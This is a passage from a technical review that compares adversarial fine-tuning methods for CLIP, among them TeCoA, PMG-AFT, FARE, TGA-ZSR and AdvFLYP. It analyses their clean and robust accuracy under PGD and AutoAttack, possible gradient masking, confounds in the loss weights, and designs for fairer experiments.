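On web data, the output penalty improved robust accuracy and the feature penalty improved clean accuracy. With the feature penalty alone, AdvFLYP's recovered share rises from 27% to 58% (calculated against TeCoA on ImageNet). Adding the output penalty as well raises robust accuracy by 2.7 points but lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

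FARE, which matches only embeddings, shows this pattern more strongly in the same tests. It had the highest clean accuracy of the fine-tuned models, 59.45%, but only 20.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below TeCoA. Its low robustness may be due more to the training than to matching embeddings. Xing and colleagues trained with two attack steps, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues used ten and found FARE and TeCoA about equally robust at this bound.

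Using few attack steps could hurt FARE in particular. Before training, a clean image's embedding equals its target, so the gradient of the squared distance is zero. The attack therefore has to start from a slightly altered image, and two steps leave little opportunity to correct a poor starting point.

### Does embedding length explain the disagreement?

Scaling embeddings to length one removes the effect of length from the Euclidean distance, and the squared distance is then directly related to the cosine:

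$$\left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\|_2^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$$

Wang and colleagues do not say whether they scaled the features before measuring Euclidean distance. If they did not, feature length could explain much of the harm. Their cosine run, which ignores length, had clean accuracy 14.7 points higher than the Euclidean run and 6.0 points higher than TeCoA (calculated). But its robust accuracy was 2.4 points lower than TeCoA's, so removing length would not resolve the whole disagreement.

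Including embedding length in the comparison cannot be harmful in every method, since FARE uses unscaled embeddings and preserves clean accuracy well. But FARE's target is fixed. If a penalty instead compares the embedding of an attacked image with the same network's embedding of the clean image, the target changes during training, and the network can lower the penalty by shrinking all its embeddings or moving them closer together.

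The TinyImageNet results are consistent with such a shortcut. The Euclidean feature run had the highest robust accuracy on TinyImageNet, and its clean accuracy of 56.05% almost matched the original CLIP's 56.03%. On other datasets it lost far more clean accuracy than TeCoA, scoring 31.40% on Food101 and 22.26% on Stanford Cars, compared with TeCoA's 52.81% and 37.89%. A penalty that held features near their pretrained values should have preserved more of that accuracy than TeCoA did. The model may have learned to give clean and attacked TinyImageNet images similar features by discarding distinctions needed to classify images in other datasets, but nobody has tested this.

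### Loss weights can decide the result

Changing the distance measure also changes the size of the penalty. When two predictions both spread probability almost evenly over 200 classes, the KL divergence between them is approximately 100 times the squared Euclidean distance, by a standard approximation. Replacing KL divergence with squared Euclidean distance at the same weight could therefore nearly eliminate the penalty.

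That may have happened in the Euclidean run on probabilities. Its means are within 1.3 points of TeCoA's, and its robust accuracies on CIFAR-100 and Food101 are identical. Wang and colleagues varied the loss weights for the KL version but report only one result for each alternative, so the comparison favours KL. A larger weight might have made Euclidean distance on probabilities work much better.

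The two AdvFLYP penalties also have equal weights, which Xing and colleagues did not tune. The equations for the output penalty apply the softmax to plain cosines, without the temperature that sharpens the main contrastive loss. If the implementation does the same, the output penalty is small, by the inequality above. For embeddings 0.12 apart, roughly the average shift under attack after AdvFLYP training, the divergence is at most 0.007. Multiplying the cosines by 10 before the softmax could increase the divergence about a hundredfold while the probabilities remain nearly equal.

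The published equations and pseudocode also differ in scale. For a batch of 256 images whose embeddings have all shifted equally, the feature penalty is 16 times as large in the pseudocode as in the equations. The output penalty is 1/256 as large, because the pseudocode averages over every image-text combination rather than every image. If both versions are taken literally, the relative weight of the two penalties differs by a factor of 4,096 (calculated). The pseudocode may just be imprecise, but following it could give quite different results.

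Even with the right scale, the gradient of a squared distance shrinks as the embeddings approach each other, whereas the gradient of an unsquared distance does not. FARE squares the distance and AdvFLYP's feature penalty does not, so AdvFLYP's penalty keeps correcting small shifts that FARE's loss would largely leave uncorrected.

### Labelled images or web data?

Xing and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wang and colleagues to the training data. They argue that attacks distort embeddings more on noisy web pairs than on labelled photographs, so a feature penalty is more useful on web data. Their ImageNet runs partly support this. The feature penalty improved clean accuracy by 3.2 points on web data but by only 1.0 on ImageNet, where it added nothing once the output penalty was in place.

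However, the feature penalty did not harm the ImageNet model, so labelled data alone cannot explain why the Euclidean feature run on TinyImageNet did so badly. A difference in scaling, weights or the fine-tuning dataset must also have contributed. The web and ImageNet runs differ in their texts, loss and attack as well as their images, so the images may not be why the benefit was smaller on ImageNet.

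The explanation also lacks a direct measurement. The angles between clean and attacked embeddings are available only for the original CLIP and the two AdvFLYP models, not for TeCoA. Measuring these angles for attacks on labelled images and on web images, with the same network and bound, would show whether attacks on web images distort embeddings more.

The output penalty's benefit for robustness is more consistent. It added 2.5 points on web data, 1.7 to TeCoA on ImageNet, and 2.1 with a contrastive loss on ImageNet class names (all three calculated). Its effect on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points on web data to a gain of 2.9 with TeCoA.

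### Mixed references

Both AdvFLYP penalties include a comparison with the frozen copy and a comparison with the trained network's own output on the clean image. The ablation switches the two comparisons on or off together, so it cannot show how much the frozen copy contributes.

One PMG-AFT run isolates the KL divergence term that uses the frozen copy. That term alone mainly raised clean accuracy, and most of the robustness gain came after adding the comparison with the network's own clean predictions. On web data, by contrast, AdvFLYP's output penalty clearly improved robustness but did not improve clean accuracy. The comparison with the network's own predictions may have the larger effect there.

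The PMG-AFT runs on features don't separate the effect of the frozen copy from that of the network's own clean predictions, because Wang and colleagues leave unclear whether they changed the measure for both comparisons or only for the one with the frozen copy. The Euclidean run on probabilities suggests they changed both, since keeping the KL comparison with the network's own clean predictions would probably have made that model more robust than TeCoA.

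Xing and colleagues also trained a version on 100,000 web pairs with only one comparison in each penalty. They conclude that the omitted comparison is important, especially for clean accuracy. But their text and equations list the two comparisons in opposite orders, so it is unclear which one they omitted.

### What a clean comparison would vary

A fair test would start from one CLIP model and train four versions, one for each combination in the table at the start of this section. All four would use the same images, texts, main loss and attack, with the frozen copy as the only reference. Their embeddings would be scaled to length one, and a separate pair of runs would test unscaled embeddings. Then adding the comparison with the network's own clean output would show whether it changes the ranking.

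The penalties have different scales, so using the same loss weight for all of them would make the test unfair. Each version needs to be tried with several weights, chosen on datasets that are not part of the final test. One could then compare clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy, rather than comparing a version that happens to favour clean images with one that favours attacked images. Repeating the test on ImageNet and web data would check Xing and colleagues' proposed explanation.

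Some existing work covers parts of this design. CAPT's ablation separates the effect of the frozen copy from that of the network's own clean predictions, but it only tests prompts on Stanford Cars and only uses probabilities. Suzuki and colleagues used clean references with ordinary CIFAR classifiers and found that representations were a better target than outputs. This contradicts PMG-AFT's ranking, but their classifiers had no zero-shot ability to preserve.

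*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) comes closer to testing which image to give the frozen copy, because it compares probabilities with the frozen copy's predictions on clean images. But it also gives some examples more weight than others, so a higher score than PMG-AFT's would not show how much the clean reference helped. The simplest missing experiment is to run PMG-AFT but give the frozen copy the clean image instead of the attacked one. This would need no extra attack, and the clean reference could be computed once per training image and reused if the images are not randomly cropped or altered.

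## How much of each gain survives stronger attacks and other data

Most of the gains described so far come from the groups that invented each method, and each group chose its own fine-tuning data, attack and training schedule. In April 2026 Xing and colleagues published results for five methods under one procedure. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 with two-step PGD at ε = 1/255 and a starting learning rate of 0.0001, using web pairs for AdvFLYP and ImageNet for the other methods. The accuracies are means over 14 other datasets, in per cent, and the recovered shares are calculated from them:

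| Method | Clean | Recovered share | PGD-10, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 100 | 3.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 0 | 33.77 | 32.17 | 16.57 | 2.49 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 27 | 35.85 | 33.89 | 17.00 | 2.26 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 76 | 21.92 | 20.97 | 3.42 | 0.14 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 18 | 37.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
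| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 27 | 35.99 | 34.94 | 19.01 | 4.15 |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.84 | 42 | 39.15 | 37.74 | 20.35 | 3.98 |

FARE keeps the most clean accuracy but is much less robust than TeCoA. PMG-AFT is slightly better than TeCoA in both clean accuracy and robustness, and AdvFLYP with penalties is better still in both. TGA-ZSR is the second most robust under PGD-10 but is no more robust than the original CLIP under AutoAttack.

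Xing and colleagues compared their own method with its rivals using a single set of training settings, which may suit some methods better than others. They also report no repeated runs. PMG-AFT's lead of 1.72 points over TeCoA under AutoAttack could be partly due to chance, since *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* found a standard deviation of about one point in mean robust accuracy over three runs of another method. However, PMG-AFT leads on 12 of the 14 datasets, and it also leads in other groups' tests.

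### TGA-ZSR: 38% under PGD, 0.07% under AutoAttack

TGA-ZSR loses all of its robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD-10, although it had also done well against CW, with 38.24%. The other fine-tuned models lose only one or two points.

A common cause of such gaps is gradient masking. A masked model has adversarial examples within the bound, but gradient-based attacks don't find them because the model's gradients are zero, are noisy or point the wrong way. The model then looks robust only to those attacks. Khodabandeh and colleagues mention gradient masking as a defence that adaptive attacks can defeat.

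The evidence for gradient masking in TGA-ZSR is mixed. Masking would produce the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, but the same model drops to 9.31% under plain PGD at 2/255, about half of TeCoA's 17.89%, and to 1.09% at 4/255. Its gradients therefore do lead to adversarial examples when the attack can use larger perturbations. A saturated cross-entropy loss can't be the whole explanation either, because CW compares class scores directly and still failed at 1/255.

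Xing and colleagues suggest that TGA-ZSR is weak at larger perturbation bounds because it may have overfitted to the strength of its training attack. They don't offer this as an explanation for the AutoAttack result.

The attack's step size might explain both. Yu and colleagues run PGD for 100 steps of 1/255 within a bound of 1/255, so each step is as large as the bound. If a model is right when a single pixel changes by −ε, 0 or ε (where ε is the bound) but wrong when it changes by ε/2, an attack that starts at 0 and always moves by ε will never find the mistake, however many steps it takes. Auto-PGD can find it because it halves its step size when progress stalls.

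TGA-ZSR also trains against two steps of this size and may learn to resist only the perturbations that such steps reach. This conjecture doesn't explain why TeCoA, which trains against the same attack, doesn't collapse. Xing and colleagues report only AutoAttack's combined result, but running its four parts separately would help distinguish this explanation from gradient masking. If Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss defeats the model by itself, the gradients are informative and the fixed steps were the problem. If only Square Attack succeeds, which uses no gradients, masking is the better explanation.

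Yu and colleagues, who introduced TGA-ZSR, found nothing like this collapse. Their 2024 paper reports 30.86% under AutoAttack at 1/255 after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, but that test used a different model from the main experiments. They set β, the weight on keeping clean images' attention maps unchanged, to 0.009 for AutoAttack and to 0.05 for the main experiments. The model with the headline results of 42.09% under PGD-100 and 56.44% on clean images therefore has no published AutoAttack score, and the AutoAttack table gives no clean accuracy for the model it covers. TGA-ZSR's recovered share of 57% can't be combined with its 30.86% because they come from different models.

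Xing and colleagues worked from the released code but do not state their β value. If it was 0.05, they may have found a weakness that the inventors' AutoAttack test did not reveal.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* retested TGA-ZSR and did not reproduce the collapse either. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, the method scored 28.89% under AutoAttack over 15 zero-shot datasets, close to the 29.6% calculated from Yu and colleagues' results on the same datasets. The encoder also withstood AutoAttack when finding the image that matches a caption, with recall of 34.27% on COCO and 61.14% on Flickr30k.

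This retest is only partly independent because it copies its FARE results from Yu and colleagues' paper, though its TGA-ZSR results are new. TGA-ZSR scores higher on TinyImageNet under AutoAttack (48.95%) than under PGD-100 (47.87%), which should rarely happen if both attacks ran on the same model.

The retest casts doubt on the headline PGD result. Under PGD-100, TGA-ZSR scores 31.50% in the retest on the 15 zero-shot datasets, while the original paper's figures average 40.6% (calculated). The two papers' AutoAttack results are much closer, so a fair estimate for TGA-ZSR on TinyImageNet is 29% to 30%, which is 3.6 to 5.3 points above TeCoA. On ImageNet, the only AutoAttack result is the collapse, and it will remain unclear whether the method or that particular model failed until someone repeats the run with a stated β.

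### Does a frozen copy help most when the fine-tuning data is narrow?

PMG-AFT's gain under AutoAttack was much larger in its own paper than in the rerun. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and measured 17.91%, compared with 10.33% for TeCoA. TinyImageNet has far fewer classes than ImageNet, so TeCoA may lose more on it and leave more for a frozen copy to save. Five comparisons at ε = 1/255 bear on this. The table shows PMG-AFT's accuracy minus TeCoA's, in points (calculated):

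| Fine-tuning data | Tested by | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | Wang and colleagues | +8.72 | +7.58 |
| TinyImageNet | Yu and colleagues | +0.79 | +4.23 |
| TinyImageNet | *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* | −5.66 | +3.05 |
| ImageNet | Ma and colleagues | −1.54 | +1.39 |
| ImageNet | Xing and colleagues | +2.90 | +1.72 |

The gains in robustness fit the idea, since all three on TinyImageNet are larger than both on ImageNet. The changes in clean accuracy, which the frozen copy is mainly supposed to protect, don't fit it. They include both increases and decreases on each dataset, and PMG-AFT's best and worst results are both on TinyImageNet.

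CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for much of the difference in robustness. Excluding them and TinyImageNet reduces the AutoAttack gain to 2.7 points in Yu and colleagues' test and 1.3 points in the 2026 retest. Without the CIFAR datasets, the gain in Xing and colleagues' ImageNet run is 1.6 points, so most of the apparent advantage of narrow data disappears. TinyImageNet and CIFAR images are small and must be enlarged for CLIP, so resolution may matter as much as the number of classes.

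Only Wang and colleagues' gain remains large after this adjustment, at 7.3 points, and their attack results look unusual. The original CLIP kept 42.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their PGD-10 attack, but only 0.77% under Xing and colleagues' PGD-10. Under Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack, TeCoA fell from 19.21% to 0.21% on the scene dataset SUN397, while other groups measured about 17% for TeCoA on that dataset after the same fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also report that training at larger perturbation bounds, up to 4/255, hardly affects clean accuracy, which a weak training attack would explain. In Khodabandeh and colleagues' tests, FARE's clean accuracy was 15 points lower after training at 4/255 than at 1/255.

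The comparisons also differ in other ways, including their test datasets. ImageNet has over ten times as many images as TinyImageNet. Wang and colleagues used half the learning rate of the three later groups in the table whose settings are given here. Xing and colleagues trained until robustness stopped improving instead of for a fixed ten epochs.

The evidence so far that narrow training data makes a frozen copy more useful is weak, and results on web data also count against it. AdvFLYP's penalties, which include a frozen copy, add 2.80 points under AutoAttack when training on web pairs. This is more than PMG-AFT adds to TeCoA on ImageNet, although web pairs are more varied and the penalties should help less there if the idea were right. A direct test would train with and without the frozen copy on two equally large sets of ImageNet images, one from 200 classes and one from 1,000.

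### Attacks larger than the training bound

All the models in the rerun were trained at ε = 1/255, so the tests at 2/255 and 4/255 measure robustness to stronger attacks than those used in training. PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA under AutoAttack falls from 1.72 points at 1/255 to 0.43 at 2/255, and at 4/255 it is slightly behind, with 2.26% against 2.49%. The gain from AdvFLYP's penalties also shrinks, from 2.80 points at 1/255 to 1.34 at 2/255, and becomes a loss of 0.17 at 4/255 (all differences calculated).

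The gain from web data shrinks less as attacks get stronger. Plain AdvFLYP leads TeCoA by 2.77, 2.44 and 1.66 points at the three bounds, and at 4/255 its accuracy is two thirds higher than TeCoA's. Apparently, a penalty that ties the network to a frozen copy or to its own clean predictions helps most near the training bound, while more varied data helps across a wider range of bounds. But at 4/255 even the best model classifies only 4% of images correctly.

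A frozen copy may still help against larger perturbations despite these results, because someone who expects attacks at 4/255 would train at that size. Wang and colleagues did so and report that PMG-AFT still outperformed TeCoA, though they tested with the PGD attack described above, which looks weak.

TGA-ZSR also does poorly beyond its training bound in the results of Yu and colleagues, who proposed it. They report only an average over attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, in which TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by 1.18 points. If the results at 1/255 are those in their main table, TGA-ZSR must average about 9.6% at the two larger bounds, behind PMG-AFT's 12.7% (calculated). TGA-ZSR leads on the overall average only because its lead at 1/255 is so large.

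### Why FARE looks weak in the rerun

In the rerun, FARE is 11.2 points less robust than TeCoA under AutoAttack, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues found the two methods equally robust. Their result held even for a ViT-B/32 trained and tested with a perturbation bound of 1/255, as in the rerun, so neither model size nor the bound can explain the gap alone.

The most likely cause is that the training attack used two steps instead of ten. Yu and colleagues also trained with two steps, on TinyImageNet, and got a similar result. FARE's accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.78% and TeCoA's was 26.55%, but FARE's clean accuracy was 14 points higher.

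Model size may still affect how much a short training attack matters. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports that a ViT-L/14 trained with FARE, again with two-step training on TinyImageNet, kept 43.51% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 17.88% for a ViT-B/32, a result taken from Yu and colleagues. The larger model's clean accuracy was only about three points higher, so most of the difference is in robustness. There is no TeCoA result for the larger model.

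The stopping rule is a less convincing explanation, because Xing and colleagues used robustness on TinyImageNet to decide when to stop training, which should favour robust models. But they do not say whether they kept the best model or the last one. The learning rate is also an unlikely cause, because it hardly affected FARE's zero-shot robustness in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* compared FARE and TeCoA on a ViT-B/16 trained at 4/255, and also found FARE about as robust and better on clean images. The rerun therefore shows how FARE performs after training with a short attack at a small bound, which is a poor guide to how it performs with the training its inventors recommend.

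### Familiar classes in unfamiliar pictures

A model may do well on ImageNet because it has learned ImageNet's style of photograph. Xing and colleagues therefore tested PMG-AFT on four datasets that share some or all of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard models misclassify, and ObjectNet shows objects in odd positions and surroundings. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then under PGD-10 at 1/255, in per cent:

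| Dataset | Original CLIP | PMG-AFT (ImageNet) | AdvFLYP with penalties (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75 / 1.14 | 61.74 / 39.42 | 52.43 / 31.15 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and so on) | 65.10 / 6.32 | 59.94 / 40.95 | 60.40 / 42.45 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47 / 5.08 | 36.91 / 25.07 | 37.07 / 25.36 |
| ObjectNet | 33.28 / 0.12 | 21.47 / 9.61 | 22.36 / 10.72 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71 / 0.09 | 12.32 / 3.01 | 13.32 / 4.04 |

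PMG-AFT scores two points higher than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images but loses more than half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A and over a third on ObjectNet. Xing and colleagues interpret the improvement on ImageNet as a sign that the model has in some way memorised that dataset's distribution.

Memorising ImageNet can't be the main reason for the losses on the other datasets, though. AdvFLYP did not train on ImageNet, and its accuracy falls almost as far, from 29.71% to 13.32% on ImageNet-A and from 33.28% to 22.36% on ObjectNet. Adversarial training itself is the more likely cause. Both models do much better on sketches, which keep an object's outline but remove its colour and texture. Recognising difficult photographs may depend more on small visual details, and a model that has learned to ignore small changes to pixels may ignore those details too.

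PMG-AFT specialises in ImageNet to some extent. Under attack, it beats AdvFLYP by 8.3 points on ImageNet but trails it by 0.3 to 1.5 points on all four ImageNet variants (calculated). These tests leave out TeCoA, so we can't tell from them whether the frozen copy reduced the losses. They also use only PGD-10, although PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP lost little on the other datasets when AutoAttack replaced it.

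### Telling a gain from a trade-off

A method can raise clean accuracy by making the model less robust. An improvement is clear when a method does better on either clean accuracy or robustness and no worse on the other, under the same strong attack. By that standard, PMG-AFT improves on TeCoA in the rerun at 1/255 and 2/255, and AdvFLYP with penalties improves on both TeCoA and PMG-AFT at all three bounds. TGA-ZSR improves on TeCoA under PGD-10 but not under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 8.75 points lower than CLIP's, and its robustness under AutoAttack is 0.02 points higher.

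Whether FARE or TeCoA is better depends on how much clean accuracy matters relative to robust accuracy. FARE is 8.10 points ahead on clean images and 11.20 behind under AutoAttack, so it is the better choice only if a point of clean accuracy counts for more than about 1.4 points of robust accuracy (calculated). Xing and colleagues average clean and AutoAttack accuracy in their ablation, which gives TeCoA 41.76 and would give FARE 40.21. If clean accuracy counted twice as much as robust accuracy, FARE would lead by 46.6 to 45.0.

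Comparing methods across a range of settings gives stronger evidence than comparing them at one. Most methods have a setting, such as the training bound or the weight on a penalty, that trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Training several models with different values of that setting gives a curve for each method and makes it possible to compare methods at equal robust accuracy. Khodabandeh and colleagues did this for LORE and for FARE with a fixed penalty on the movement of clean embeddings. LORE's curve lay above the other, with more robustness at similar or better clean accuracy.

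The rerun has only one result for FARE, a robust accuracy of 3.42%. Khodabandeh and colleagues also trained FARE on a ViT-B/32 at 2/255. It lost 9.9 points of clean accuracy and had 26.7% accuracy under AutoAttack's two gradient attacks at 2/255. In the rerun, AdvFLYP with penalties lost 6.2 points and had 20.35% accuracy under the full AutoAttack at that bound. The datasets differ, so these results can't rank the two methods, but they suggest that FARE could be far more robust than it was in the rerun if it were trained at a larger bound.

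Wang et al. and Yu et al. instead plot each method as a single point beside a straight reference line. The line's slope reflects a choice about how much clean accuracy a given gain in robustness is worth, so a method further from the line isn't necessarily better.

Interpolating between the weights of the original CLIP and TeCoA would give a more useful reference curve. If clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack changed in proportion, a blend with PMG-AFT's clean accuracy of 54.25% would have about 23% under AutoAttack, and one with FARE's 59.45% would have about 8% (calculated). PMG-AFT and FARE are both more than ten points higher, but the real curve may not be straight. Wang and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with such blends only under a PGD attack that looks weak. Repeating the comparison with AutoAttack would require only a few blends and no new training.
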